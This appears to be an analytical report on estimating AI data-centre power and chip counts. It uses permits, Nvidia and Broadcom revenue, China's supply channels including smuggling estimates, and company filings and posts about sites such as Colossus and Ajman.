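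By July the plant had grown a great deal, though reports differ on how much. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) bases its count on regulators' emails. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reports that regulators counted 69 turbines by July and puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 MW. The two counts may be from different dates. Either way, the turbines' capacity had been too small for the claimed gigawatt and was now larger than the data centre's, which is just over 1.2 gigawatts according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026).

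Skidmore writes that the company has reportedly agreed to remove 69 of the temporary turbines over a year and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. State regulators approved 41 turbines for that plant in March and upheld the permit in November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) that a federal judge refused on 30 October to dismiss the lawsuit over the temporary turbines and rejected xAI's argument that they were exempt as mobile equipment.

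Musk says the new grid connection will provide "almost a gigawatt" more. The TVA has confirmed the connection but not its size.

### Why connection requests overstate what companies will build

A request for power is a much weaker sign of future capacity than a finished substation. Developers may approach several utilities about the same project but build in only one place. They also have reason to ask early for the most power they might want, because a late request can mean a long wait. Some never secure the money, customers or equipment they need to build.

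At the end of 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 200 gigawatts of connection requests from large users, mostly for data centres. That was over twice the highest demand its grid had ever met. Few people expect all of these projects to be built within a few years.

Plans for private power plants raise a similar problem. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres. The sites in Epoch AI's directory have a total facility power of 19.6 gigawatts, about a ninth as much. The comparison is rough, since the directory covers perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity and some of the gas plants are years away, but the gap is large enough that many of the planned projects may never be built.

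Even the size of a single power request can be unclear. In May 2025 the utility MLGW said that xAI had first asked for 260 MW at Colossus 2 and that they had since discussed anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. MLGW had no final request and was not studying one. A list of planned loads could have cited the utility for either number. The higher one is close to what Musk now claims, but nobody could have known that from the request.

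The money an applicant has spent is a better guide. MLGW and the TVA require an engineering study for any load of 5 MW or more, and the applicant pays for it. For its first 150 MW, xAI also paid for transmission upgrades and the new substation. A company could still abandon a project after paying for these, but it would lose far more than by dropping an enquiry.

### What different governments disclose

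**Local records in the United States** are often detailed, but no single register covers the country. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records behind a public data centre tracker. For California, the tracker uses the registers of regional air districts, the state energy commission's case files and a database of environmental reviews. For Virginia, it combines state air permits and lists of backup generators with county land-use decisions. County property records identify the owners. Some local governments put few permits online, so a missing document may mean only that the county hasn't published it.

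The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report that power every year, together with their energy and water use. Installed IT power is almost exactly the figure that outsiders lack. Officials with access can look it up for each site, while Epoch has to estimate it to within a factor of 1.4. The rules adopted in 2024 keep the reports on individual sites confidential, and the public database gives only totals. The underlying law also requires operators to publish information themselves, with an exception for trade secrets.

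The totals still help check whether a set of estimates for a whole country is plausible. Local files may contain more about a particular site. In Ireland, for example, UnGovr draws on planning decisions, environmental licences and publications from the grid operator.

**Federal surveys in the United States** have a similar limitation. In 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of data centres in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia. The surveys are meant to produce statistics on energy use, not to publish figures for named sites. They could improve national estimates a good deal without resolving disputes about a single campus.

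**China** requires large projects to pass an energy review before construction, and provincial authorities publish some of the decisions, though unevenly. If a decision gives a project's expected annual electricity use, an analyst can divide it by 8,760 hours to get the average power. This is planned power, not measured power. It is also harder to judge whether the decision is independent of the operator when the operator is a state company and the reviewer is another part of the state. In that case, a satellite image that matched the decision would be stronger corroboration than a second official document.

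### Which claims the records can support

Permits and power records are most useful for checking claims about a site's buildings, generators and electricity supply. If a permit lists three buildings and an image shows three, or an operator reports 12 turbines and an analyst counts 12, the match corroborates the claim. A utility can also corroborate a company's statement about its grid supply. Even a project approved by several agencies is only a plan until there is evidence of construction.

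Analysts usually still have to infer IT power, because permits and power records give generator capacity or the supply to the whole site. They must assume how much of the load the backup generators cover and how much power goes to cooling. These assumptions differ from those in the cooling model, so agreement between the two estimates is some evidence that they are right.

The records contain almost nothing about chips. An air regulator needs to know what a generator emits, and a utility needs to know how much power its customer will draw, but neither needs to know which processors the electricity runs. A company can replace every chip in a building without changing its generators or grid connection, in which case there may be no new permit. Contracts for computing don't supply this information either. Of the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026, the Better Data Center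 Project could link only between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites.

Power records can put an upper limit on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware reports a plan for about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in four Colossus buildings, and quotes a forecast by Musk of around 1.2 million chips of the same generation at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 860,000 chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, and 1.2 million would need 2.4 gigawatts. Skidmore gives the campus a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts once two more buildings open. The plan for 860,000 is just about possible if Skidmore's figure refers to IT power, but 1.2 million looks too high unless Musk is counting chips differently or including other sites. The permits would look the same if the campus had only half as many chips as planned.

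## How many AI chips can sales and procurement records account for?

Analysts can estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold worldwide from its quarterly revenue and the rough price of its chips. This estimate doesn't show which buildings the chips went to. Permits and satellite images identify particular buildings, but analysts then have to guess at the chips inside.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales in three steps.

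1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports for computing hardware, leaving out networking equipment. In the nine months to October 2025 this was $111 billion.
2. Divide it among chip types. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often give shares on earnings calls. In the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, made up nearly 70%.
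3. Divide the revenue for each type by its average price, which Epoch gathers from press reports and analysts.

The price is the least certain of these. Reports for the H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch puts Nvidia's revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200) at about $126 billion, and a modest change in price changes the count a good deal:

- $126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips
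- $126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5 million chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China up to October 2025. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure means 3 million chips. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which is close, and 2.5 million Blackwells, which is about 15% too low. These errors are small compared with those of the cooling model. However, the revenue figures and the chip counts both come from Nvidia, so their agreement mostly shows that Epoch's prices are about right.

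Epoch uses a different method for Google, because Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres. It starts with the revenue of Broadcom, the company that arranges the chips' production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom processors, and perhaps 90% of the custom-processor revenue came from Google, or roughly $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price of each TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which gives $12,000 for the newest type, the v7, and $4,100 for the v6e.

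If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on v7s, it would have bought 1 million chips, or 2.3 million H100e at about 2.3 H100e per chip. If it had spent it all on v6es, it would have bought 2.9 million chips, or 2.7 million H100e at about 0.93 H100e per chip. A mistake about the mix of these two types therefore has little effect on the estimate of computing capacity, because price rises with performance. A mistake about much older chips would matter more, because they give far less computing per dollar.

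Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was far too high. In January 2026 it estimated 2.5 million, and it wrote in a note to its data that it was relatively confident shipments had exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Epoch had started from two large Amazon sites where it believed there were about a million Trainium2s, then scaled up to allow for Amazon's other data centres. The two sites gave a reasonable minimum, but the scaling was mostly guesswork.

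The mistake had little effect on the world total. Each Trainium2 chip has about two-thirds the computing capacity of an H100, so 1.1 million of them equal about 730,000 H100e, under 4% of the capacity that all makers had sold by then. Nvidia's market share is so large that a 15% error in its sales would change the total more than an 80% error in Amazon's.

### Few makers, many buyers

The total number of AI chips is easier to estimate than the location of any one chip, because almost every advanced chip passes through the same few companies before it is sold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. After that, a chip may go through a server assembler and a distributor before it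 reaches one of a great many buyers, and none of them has to tell the public where it ends up.

The bottleneck also provides a check on sales estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* calculates how many silicon wafers and how much packaging and memory the estimated number of chips of each type would have needed, then compares these amounts with estimates of what suppliers could produce. If the chips would have needed more packaging than TSMC could provide, the sales estimate must be too high.

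This calculation works better as an upper limit than as a count, because it starts from the same sales estimates it is meant to test. Still, evidence from suppliers can be very good. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch now considers that forecast quite consistent with Amazon's disclosure, and it was much closer to the disclosure than Epoch's own first estimate from data centres.

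Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Confidence is highest in the estimates for Nvidia and lowest in those for Amazon.

### The world total and its owners

Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that, by Epoch's estimate, the total grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. That implies about 31 million H100e by mid-2026.

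Sales have kept growing since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments alone at 2 million H100e in the third quarter, double the second quarter's total. The world total had probably passed 40 million H100e by December, though this is an extrapolation.

The growth rate depends on the unit. Epoch's second index measures how many requests a chip could serve at once when running AI agents, and on that index the same stock of chips grew 4.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory, which H100e ignores. The second index is also theoretical, and when Epoch checked it on one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 produced about half the calculated output.

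Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

These figures must be in H100 equivalents (H100e), not chips, because China has far more chips than the 1.12 million given as its share. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, includes about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s and 1.25 million Huawei Ascends, already more than twice that number. Converted to H100e, China's legal imports and its Ascends come to 1.16 million. An article in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives the same H100e figure for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The unit matters because an H20 is worth only 0.15 H100e, while a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, is worth about 2.5.

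Epoch AI estimates who bought the chips; nobody traced them to their owners. Epoch explains that Nvidia reports only the combined share of its data centre revenue that comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch divides this among them using analysts' estimates. For 2025, it attributes 21% to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

Epoch also compares these shares with what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share at 11% for 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending while it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch found this unlikely and raised the share. The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, while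 the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had met its plan.

Researchers therefore have to infer how much computing capacity each company owns, even when the company is well known, though the broad pattern is fairly reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about 5 million H100e, and Meta had about 2.3 million. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so most of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use is attributed to other companies.

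The 3.36 million H100e with other owners, about a sixth of the total, include some whose owners are known. Epoch AI has confident estimates for Tesla and some other companies but puts them in this group to keep its charts simple. Smaller cloud companies probably hold much of the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are, either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the sites in Epoch's directory held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. That is well below the 78% that Epoch could assign to a company nine months earlier.

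The breakdown by owner dates from the end of 2025. If the shares had stayed the same, about 24 million of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would belong to named companies, 1.7 million to Chinese ones and 5.2 million to others. The figure for others may well be too low, because Nvidia said that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so Epoch can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU.

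### From a sale to a working chip

A chip in the sales total may be months away from use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and the buyer has to install it. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks.

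Because sales are growing so fast, even a short delay between selling chips and putting them into service makes a large difference to how many are running. If the delay were one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would have been running at that point. If it were two quarters, 12 million would have been. With a one-quarter delay, about 25 million of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 would be running then.

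Company statements can leave it unclear whether chips have only arrived or are already working. Amazon, for example, said its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean either.

Epoch's totals exclude chips that Nvidia has made but not sold, but include chips that a buyer keeps in a warehouse, and Nvidia's revenue figures don't distinguish these from chips in use. If a buyer resells chips, the world total stays correct, but Epoch's figures may list the chips under the wrong owner or country.

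Chip failures matter less, at least for now. Epoch doesn't subtract chips that have broken or gone out of service, and it puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. Its quarterly estimates add up to only about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023, so if all of them had stopped working, the mid-2026 total would fall by about 5%. Early failures among newer chips would lower it further. Smuggled chips may be especially hard to keep running because Nvidia won't service them.

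### China's four channels

AI chips reach China by routes that leave very different amounts of paperwork. Aqib Zakaria's supply-side estimate for ChinaTalk adds up the chips from four of these routes.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2 |
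| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million | 7 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The last column shows how quickly confidence falls when there are fewer records. Legal imports come mainly from Nvidia, which designed the H800 and the H20 specifically for China, so its revenue from those chips comes from Chinese customers. The largest uncertainty is over the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide.

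For chips made in China, the interval may be too narrow. Zakaria considers this estimate fairly reliable because it draws on company reports. But Huawei makes more than three-quarters of the total, and the Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, which relies on outside analysts for them. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and the investment firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Even without its figure, the estimate would be uncertain because it is unclear how many H100e each Ascend chip is worth.

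Remote access means renting chips in other countries over the internet. Zakaria estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the author chooses. The most important input is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Another is a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements, which can hardly be more than a guess. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies based in China, and none would say.

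These rented chips are not in China, and most of them presumably already appear in Epoch's figures under Oracle or another owner. Adding China's 2.8 million H100e to other countries' totals would count those chips twice. The chips inside China total closer to 1.8 million H100e.

The interval for the total is too wide because Zakaria added up the four lower bounds and the four upper bounds. The four estimates are unlikely to all be far too low at the same time. If their errors were independent, the interval would be very roughly 2.2 to 4 million H100e. Zakaria also added the bounds for 2024 to those for 2025 when estimating smuggled chips, which makes that range too wide as well. Simulating both years together still gives an upper bound about 5.5 times the lower one, so the smuggling estimate remains much less certain than those for the other channels.

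### How one prosecution moved the smuggling estimate

American export rules bar the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, which created a market for smuggled ones. Zakaria first estimated that smugglers brought in 240,000 H100e in 2025. Then news came out that US prosecutors had charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to China. The chips had moved months earlier, but the news led Zakaria to raise the lower limit for smuggling in the simulation, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

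Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists all the cases of alleged diversion it could find, which total about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro accounts for half of that, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for most of the rest. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be another explanation. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though it implies that most of the servers in the case did.

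To estimate total smuggling from these cases, Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of it, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. For every 100,000 H100e of known smuggling, a detection rate of 10% would mean a total of 1 million, and a rate of 80% would mean 125,000. The 25% figure comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are reasonable comparisons when nothing better exists, but smuggling servers, unlike evading tax, involves moving tonnes of equipment across a border, so the detection rate may be different.

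Epoch makes a second estimate from the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Epoch's estimate, to the end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
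|---|---|---|
| From known diversions | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| From dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two methods' estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring. Epoch's combined estimate also falls within ChinaTalk's interval, but this is weaker evidence because both draw on the same earlier work. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure, and Epoch reused parts of the model behind it. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100e, but many were older A100s, so Epoch converts the think tank's estimate to only 103,000 H100e.

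Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about chip types. For 2025, Epoch estimates 280,000 smuggled chips and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000. The gap is wider in H100e, at 480,000 against 312,000, because Epoch thinks about half the chips were Blackwells.

Epoch's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips to the 1.16 million H100e of legal imports and Huawei chips gives China about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch separately estimates that about 10% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The two estimates of China's share are close, though they cover different periods and use different methods.

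### Does demand confirm the total?

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino works from demand instead, estimating how much computing China's AI services need. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors did not compare figures until both had finished.

The calculation starts with inference, which means running finished models, for example to answer users' questions. Corvino estimates that all of China's inference would require 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers are the largest group and need about 50,000 H100e, while 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000. Corvino estimates training separately, from the computing time that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for one of its models.

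- Inference: 237,000 H100e ÷ 55% average use = 431,000 H100e
- Training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 working hours per chip = 128,000 H100e
- Chips needed for both: about 558,000 H100e
- Total stock: 558,000 ÷ 20% of all chips in operation = 2.8 million H100e

The last step divides the result of the earlier steps by 20%, which multiplies it by five. Corvino chose 20% based on conversations and published discussion, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

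| Assumed share of chips in operation | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

Across this range, each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e on average. Near 20%, a point changes it by about 140,000, while going from 10% to 11% lowers it by about 500,000. If Corvino had picked 15% or 25%, both well within the range, the two estimates would have agreed noticeably less closely.

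A more basic problem is that dividing by 20% counts some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that are doing any work at a given moment. But the 558,000 H100e already include idle time, because Corvino divided inference by 55% and assumed that training chips work for only four months a year. Taken literally, the definition means that only the computing in progress at an average moment should be divided by 20%. Training averages about 34,000 H100e over the year. Adding inference makes 271,000, and dividing that by 20% gives a total of about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

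Corvino may have meant the share of chips that are in service, whether busy or idle. The arithmetic then works, but four out of five Chinese chips would have to be in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. That is hard to believe, because even if chips took two full quarters to enter service, 60% of those sold worldwide would be in service. If 60% of China's chips were in service, the same workloads would imply a stock of only 930,000 H100e, which is less than China has from legal imports and its own factories.

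The workload estimate could instead be too low. Corvino is least sure about surveillance, military and industrial uses, which the estimate puts at 45,000 H100e in total, and says that military use leaves almost no public trace. The two estimates also cover slightly different things, because the supply-side total includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent rather than own.

The match at 2.8 million is therefore weak evidence for either estimate. The supply-side count is better because public records support at least part of it. Corvino's method could become a real check if Chinese operators disclosed what share of their chips are in service and how heavily those chips are used.

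## How far can companies' and governments' own figures be trusted?

The people who run a data centre know how many chips it holds, of which types, and how much power the chips draw. Outsiders have to estimate these figures, though companies and governments publish some of them. A figure that nobody else has checked is only an assertion, but some assertions are much more believable than others. One way to judge them is by how much a false figure would harm whoever published it.

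### What a false figure would cost

The list runs from the most costly kind of false statement to the least.

1. **Securities filings.** A company that misstates an important fact to investors risks lawsuits and action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a quarterly report filed in August 2026, SpaceX put its computing capacity at 1.4 GW on 30 June, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, a market commentary. Auditors do not vouch for that number, however. They audit the annual accounts, which are in dollars, not gigawatts.
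2. **Statements to regulators.** False information can cost a company a fine or its permit. The water flow in the permit for Google's Omaha site, for example, agrees closely with the cooling towers in satellite images. But a regulator learns only what the rules require, and for about a year no permit covered the gas turbines at Colossus.
3. **Sustainability reports.** Crusoe's 2024 impact report was one of Epoch AI's sources for the power capacity and number of GPUs at Abilene. Readers of such reports mostly look for emissions, so a wrong chip count would probably cost little more than embarrassment.
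4. **Press releases.** In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Two gigawatts would make that true, and so would six.
5. **Executives' social-media posts.** On 25 September 2026 Elon Musk posted the number of chips of each type at both Colossus sites, along with a delivery that depended on luck.

The order is only rough, because investors can also sue over a press release or a post. It also doesn't match how detailed the statements are. Musk's post is the most detailed of the five examples, while Anthropic's prospectus, a far more serious document, gives no figures in gigawatts.

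### Testing a post against a filing

Musk's post lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1, and 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, for a total of 780,000 chips. SpaceX's quarterly reports give a figure for "nameplate compute draw", which the company calculates by multiplying the number of GPUs installed by their power draw. The combined power draw of the chips Musk lists should roughly match that figure.

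Suppose each of the newer chips needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and each H100 or H200 about 1.2.

- 580,000 GB200s and GB300s × 2 kilowatts = 1.16 GW
- 200,000 H100s and H200s × 1.2 kilowatts = 0.24 GW
- Total = 1.4 GW

Musk expected another 220,000 GB300s to be fully operational the following week, which would raise the total to about 1.84 GW. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW for 30 September, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. That figure is between the totals with and without these chips, as expected if workers had already installed many of them by then.

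The comparison also clears up two ambiguities. Musk must have meant single GPUs, because if he had been counting GB200s and GB300s as units of two GPUs each, the first 780,000 would have needed about 2.6 GW. And SpaceX's power figure must cover more than the chips themselves, because even a million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, about the most that any of these types uses, would draw only 1.4 GW.

The link to a figure SpaceX has given its investors makes the casual post more credible, but it is not independent confirmation because both figures come from SpaceX.

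SpaceX's own figures, like the turbine count, cast doubt on Musk's claim that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster when it started up. SpaceX reported 0.6 GW across all its sites at the end of September 2025 and 1.4 GW at the end of June 2026. Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 0.3 GW of each total, so Colossus 2 was probably well short of a gigawatt when it opened in January 2026.

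In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, SpaceX claims to have been the first to deploy a coherent "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. The glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" as covering infrastructure "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" approximately a gigawatt or more, so a half-full site would qualify if its design were large enough. The prospectus's claim is easier to defend than Musk's, but it gives outsiders less information about what was running.

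### Chips, megawatts or money

The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that SpaceX's 2026 listing documents put the Colossus sites at roughly 100,000 H100s, 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s, with at least 220,000 more GB300s planned. The H100 figure is hard to reconcile with the 150,000 in Musk's post. The documents may leave out part of Colossus 1.

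According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the filing lists the types of chip Anthropic uses and what it has agreed to pay each supplier, but gives no figure in gigawatts and no percentage for each type. The commitments include about $161 billion in rent for TPUs from Broadcom, at least $114.5 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX.

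The reported total for Anthropic's data centre commitments has kept rising. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a confidential draft filing that put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more in September. Tom's Hardware added up the deals in the public version and got about $782–807 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* gives the total from the amended filing. New deals explain much of the rise, but these sums also mix minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates.

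Dividing the money spent by a price per chip can give a badly wrong estimate of the number of chips, as SpaceX's own contracts show. According to the company's revised prospectus, quoted by Robonomics in *SpaceX*, its first agreements with Anthropic covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. Google, according to Heffernan, agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000, more than twice as much per GPU.

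- Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 = about $3,850 per GPU per month
- Google: $920 million ÷ 110,000 = about $8,360 per GPU per month

Google may be getting newer chips or better terms of service. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month. That is enough to rent 370,000 GPUs at Google's price, or more than 800,000 at Anthropic's earlier price.

Suppliers' filings provide some of the missing detail. Anthropic said Broadcom would supply multiple gigawatts, and Broadcom put the figure at about 3.5 GW in a securities filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found a lease of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus in a filing by the data centre company TeraWulf. It also found that CoreWeave had announced a deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a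 press release but had not mentioned it in any SEC filing. A supplier has its own reasons to make a deal look large, but it answers to different investors, so its filing is a better check than a second statement from Anthropic.

### The steel at Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. It said builders had already broken ground. A satellite image from the day before the announcement shows a marked-out perimeter and disturbed earth, so the Federation of American Scientists judged that claim accurate.

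The opening date was less clear. According to the release, as carried in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and was on track for completion in 15 months, which is January 2026 if counted from October 2024. The two dates are compatible if Khazna meant to open some halls before finishing the rest, or if it was counting from earlier in 2024, when the first construction yards appeared in images.

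In an update on 21 April 2025, carried by Mid-East.Info, Khazna described the steel structures as "now complete". An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. Work could have progressed in the 18 days between the image and the update, but later images are stronger evidence against the claim. In late May and early June, builders were still laying slabs over the foundation layer. The metal framework was nearing completion only around 22 August, four months after the announcement, and part of the eastern end still had none.

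Khazna may have made the statement in good faith. The Federation allows that the company may define "steel structures" in a way that excludes the framework visible in the images. Khazna may also have meant only the steel for the first phase, since the same sentence gives a date for the "initial project phase". Or the steel may have been ready at a factory. The images can't rule out any of these explanations. But a reader who took the words in their usual sense would have thought the building was months further along than it was.

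The same update moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, at least 15 months after the original opening date. The new date was much more realistic, since it allowed 26 months from October 2024, and the Federation gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. December was still the target in February 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026). So images contradict one claim in the press release and support another.

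Trade coverage did not catch the problem. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* repeated the steel claim and correctly attributed it to the company. Someone who found the claim on several sites might have thought it well supported, even though every copy came from Khazna.

Epoch AI also used Ajman's delay to estimate when OpenAI's Stargate UAE would open, because the buildings are similar. It estimated that the first two Stargate buildings would open on 1 December 2026, since in November 2025 they looked three to six months behind Ajman but were going up faster.

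### How true figures mislead

Most misleading figures are true but selective. A company can choose among several true numbers for the same site, and the largest usually makes the best headline. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* gives three sizes for one project: a 200 MW first phase, within a 1 GW cluster, within a 5 GW campus. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the cluster's operating capacity as zero.

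Much of the confusion goes away once a figure has a stage attached to it.

| Stage | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Somebody has announced a size | The 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi |
| Contracted | A customer has agreed to pay | Broadcom's 3.5 GW for Anthropic from 2027 |
| Built | The building and its equipment are in place | Abilene's third and fourth buildings in March 2026 |
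| Energised | Power reaches the computers | Oracle's 200 MW at Abilene in April 2026 |

A contract is a firmer commitment than a plan, but how firm depends on its terms. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice after a short initial period.

The wording of these figures also matters. In October 2025 Anthropic announced access to "up to" a million TPUs and said it expected well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips* (2025). The first statement would have been true even if Google had delivered only 600,000 TPUs. Musk's September post covers both chips already in place and deliveries expected by late December. Adding the two gives 1.44 million chips, almost twice the 780,000 he described as already there.

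Khazna's 100 MW could be either facility power or IT power. Data Center Dynamics describes it as IT capacity, and the breakdown into 20 halls of 5 MW also suggests this. If it were facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave only 71 MW for computers.

Nvidia's server names add to the confusion over whether "GB200" means one GPU or two. The GB200 NVL72 server has 72 B200 GPUs but, strictly speaking, only 36 GB200s. A buyer of 1,000 of these servers could therefore truthfully report either 36,000 GB200s or 72,000 GPUs.

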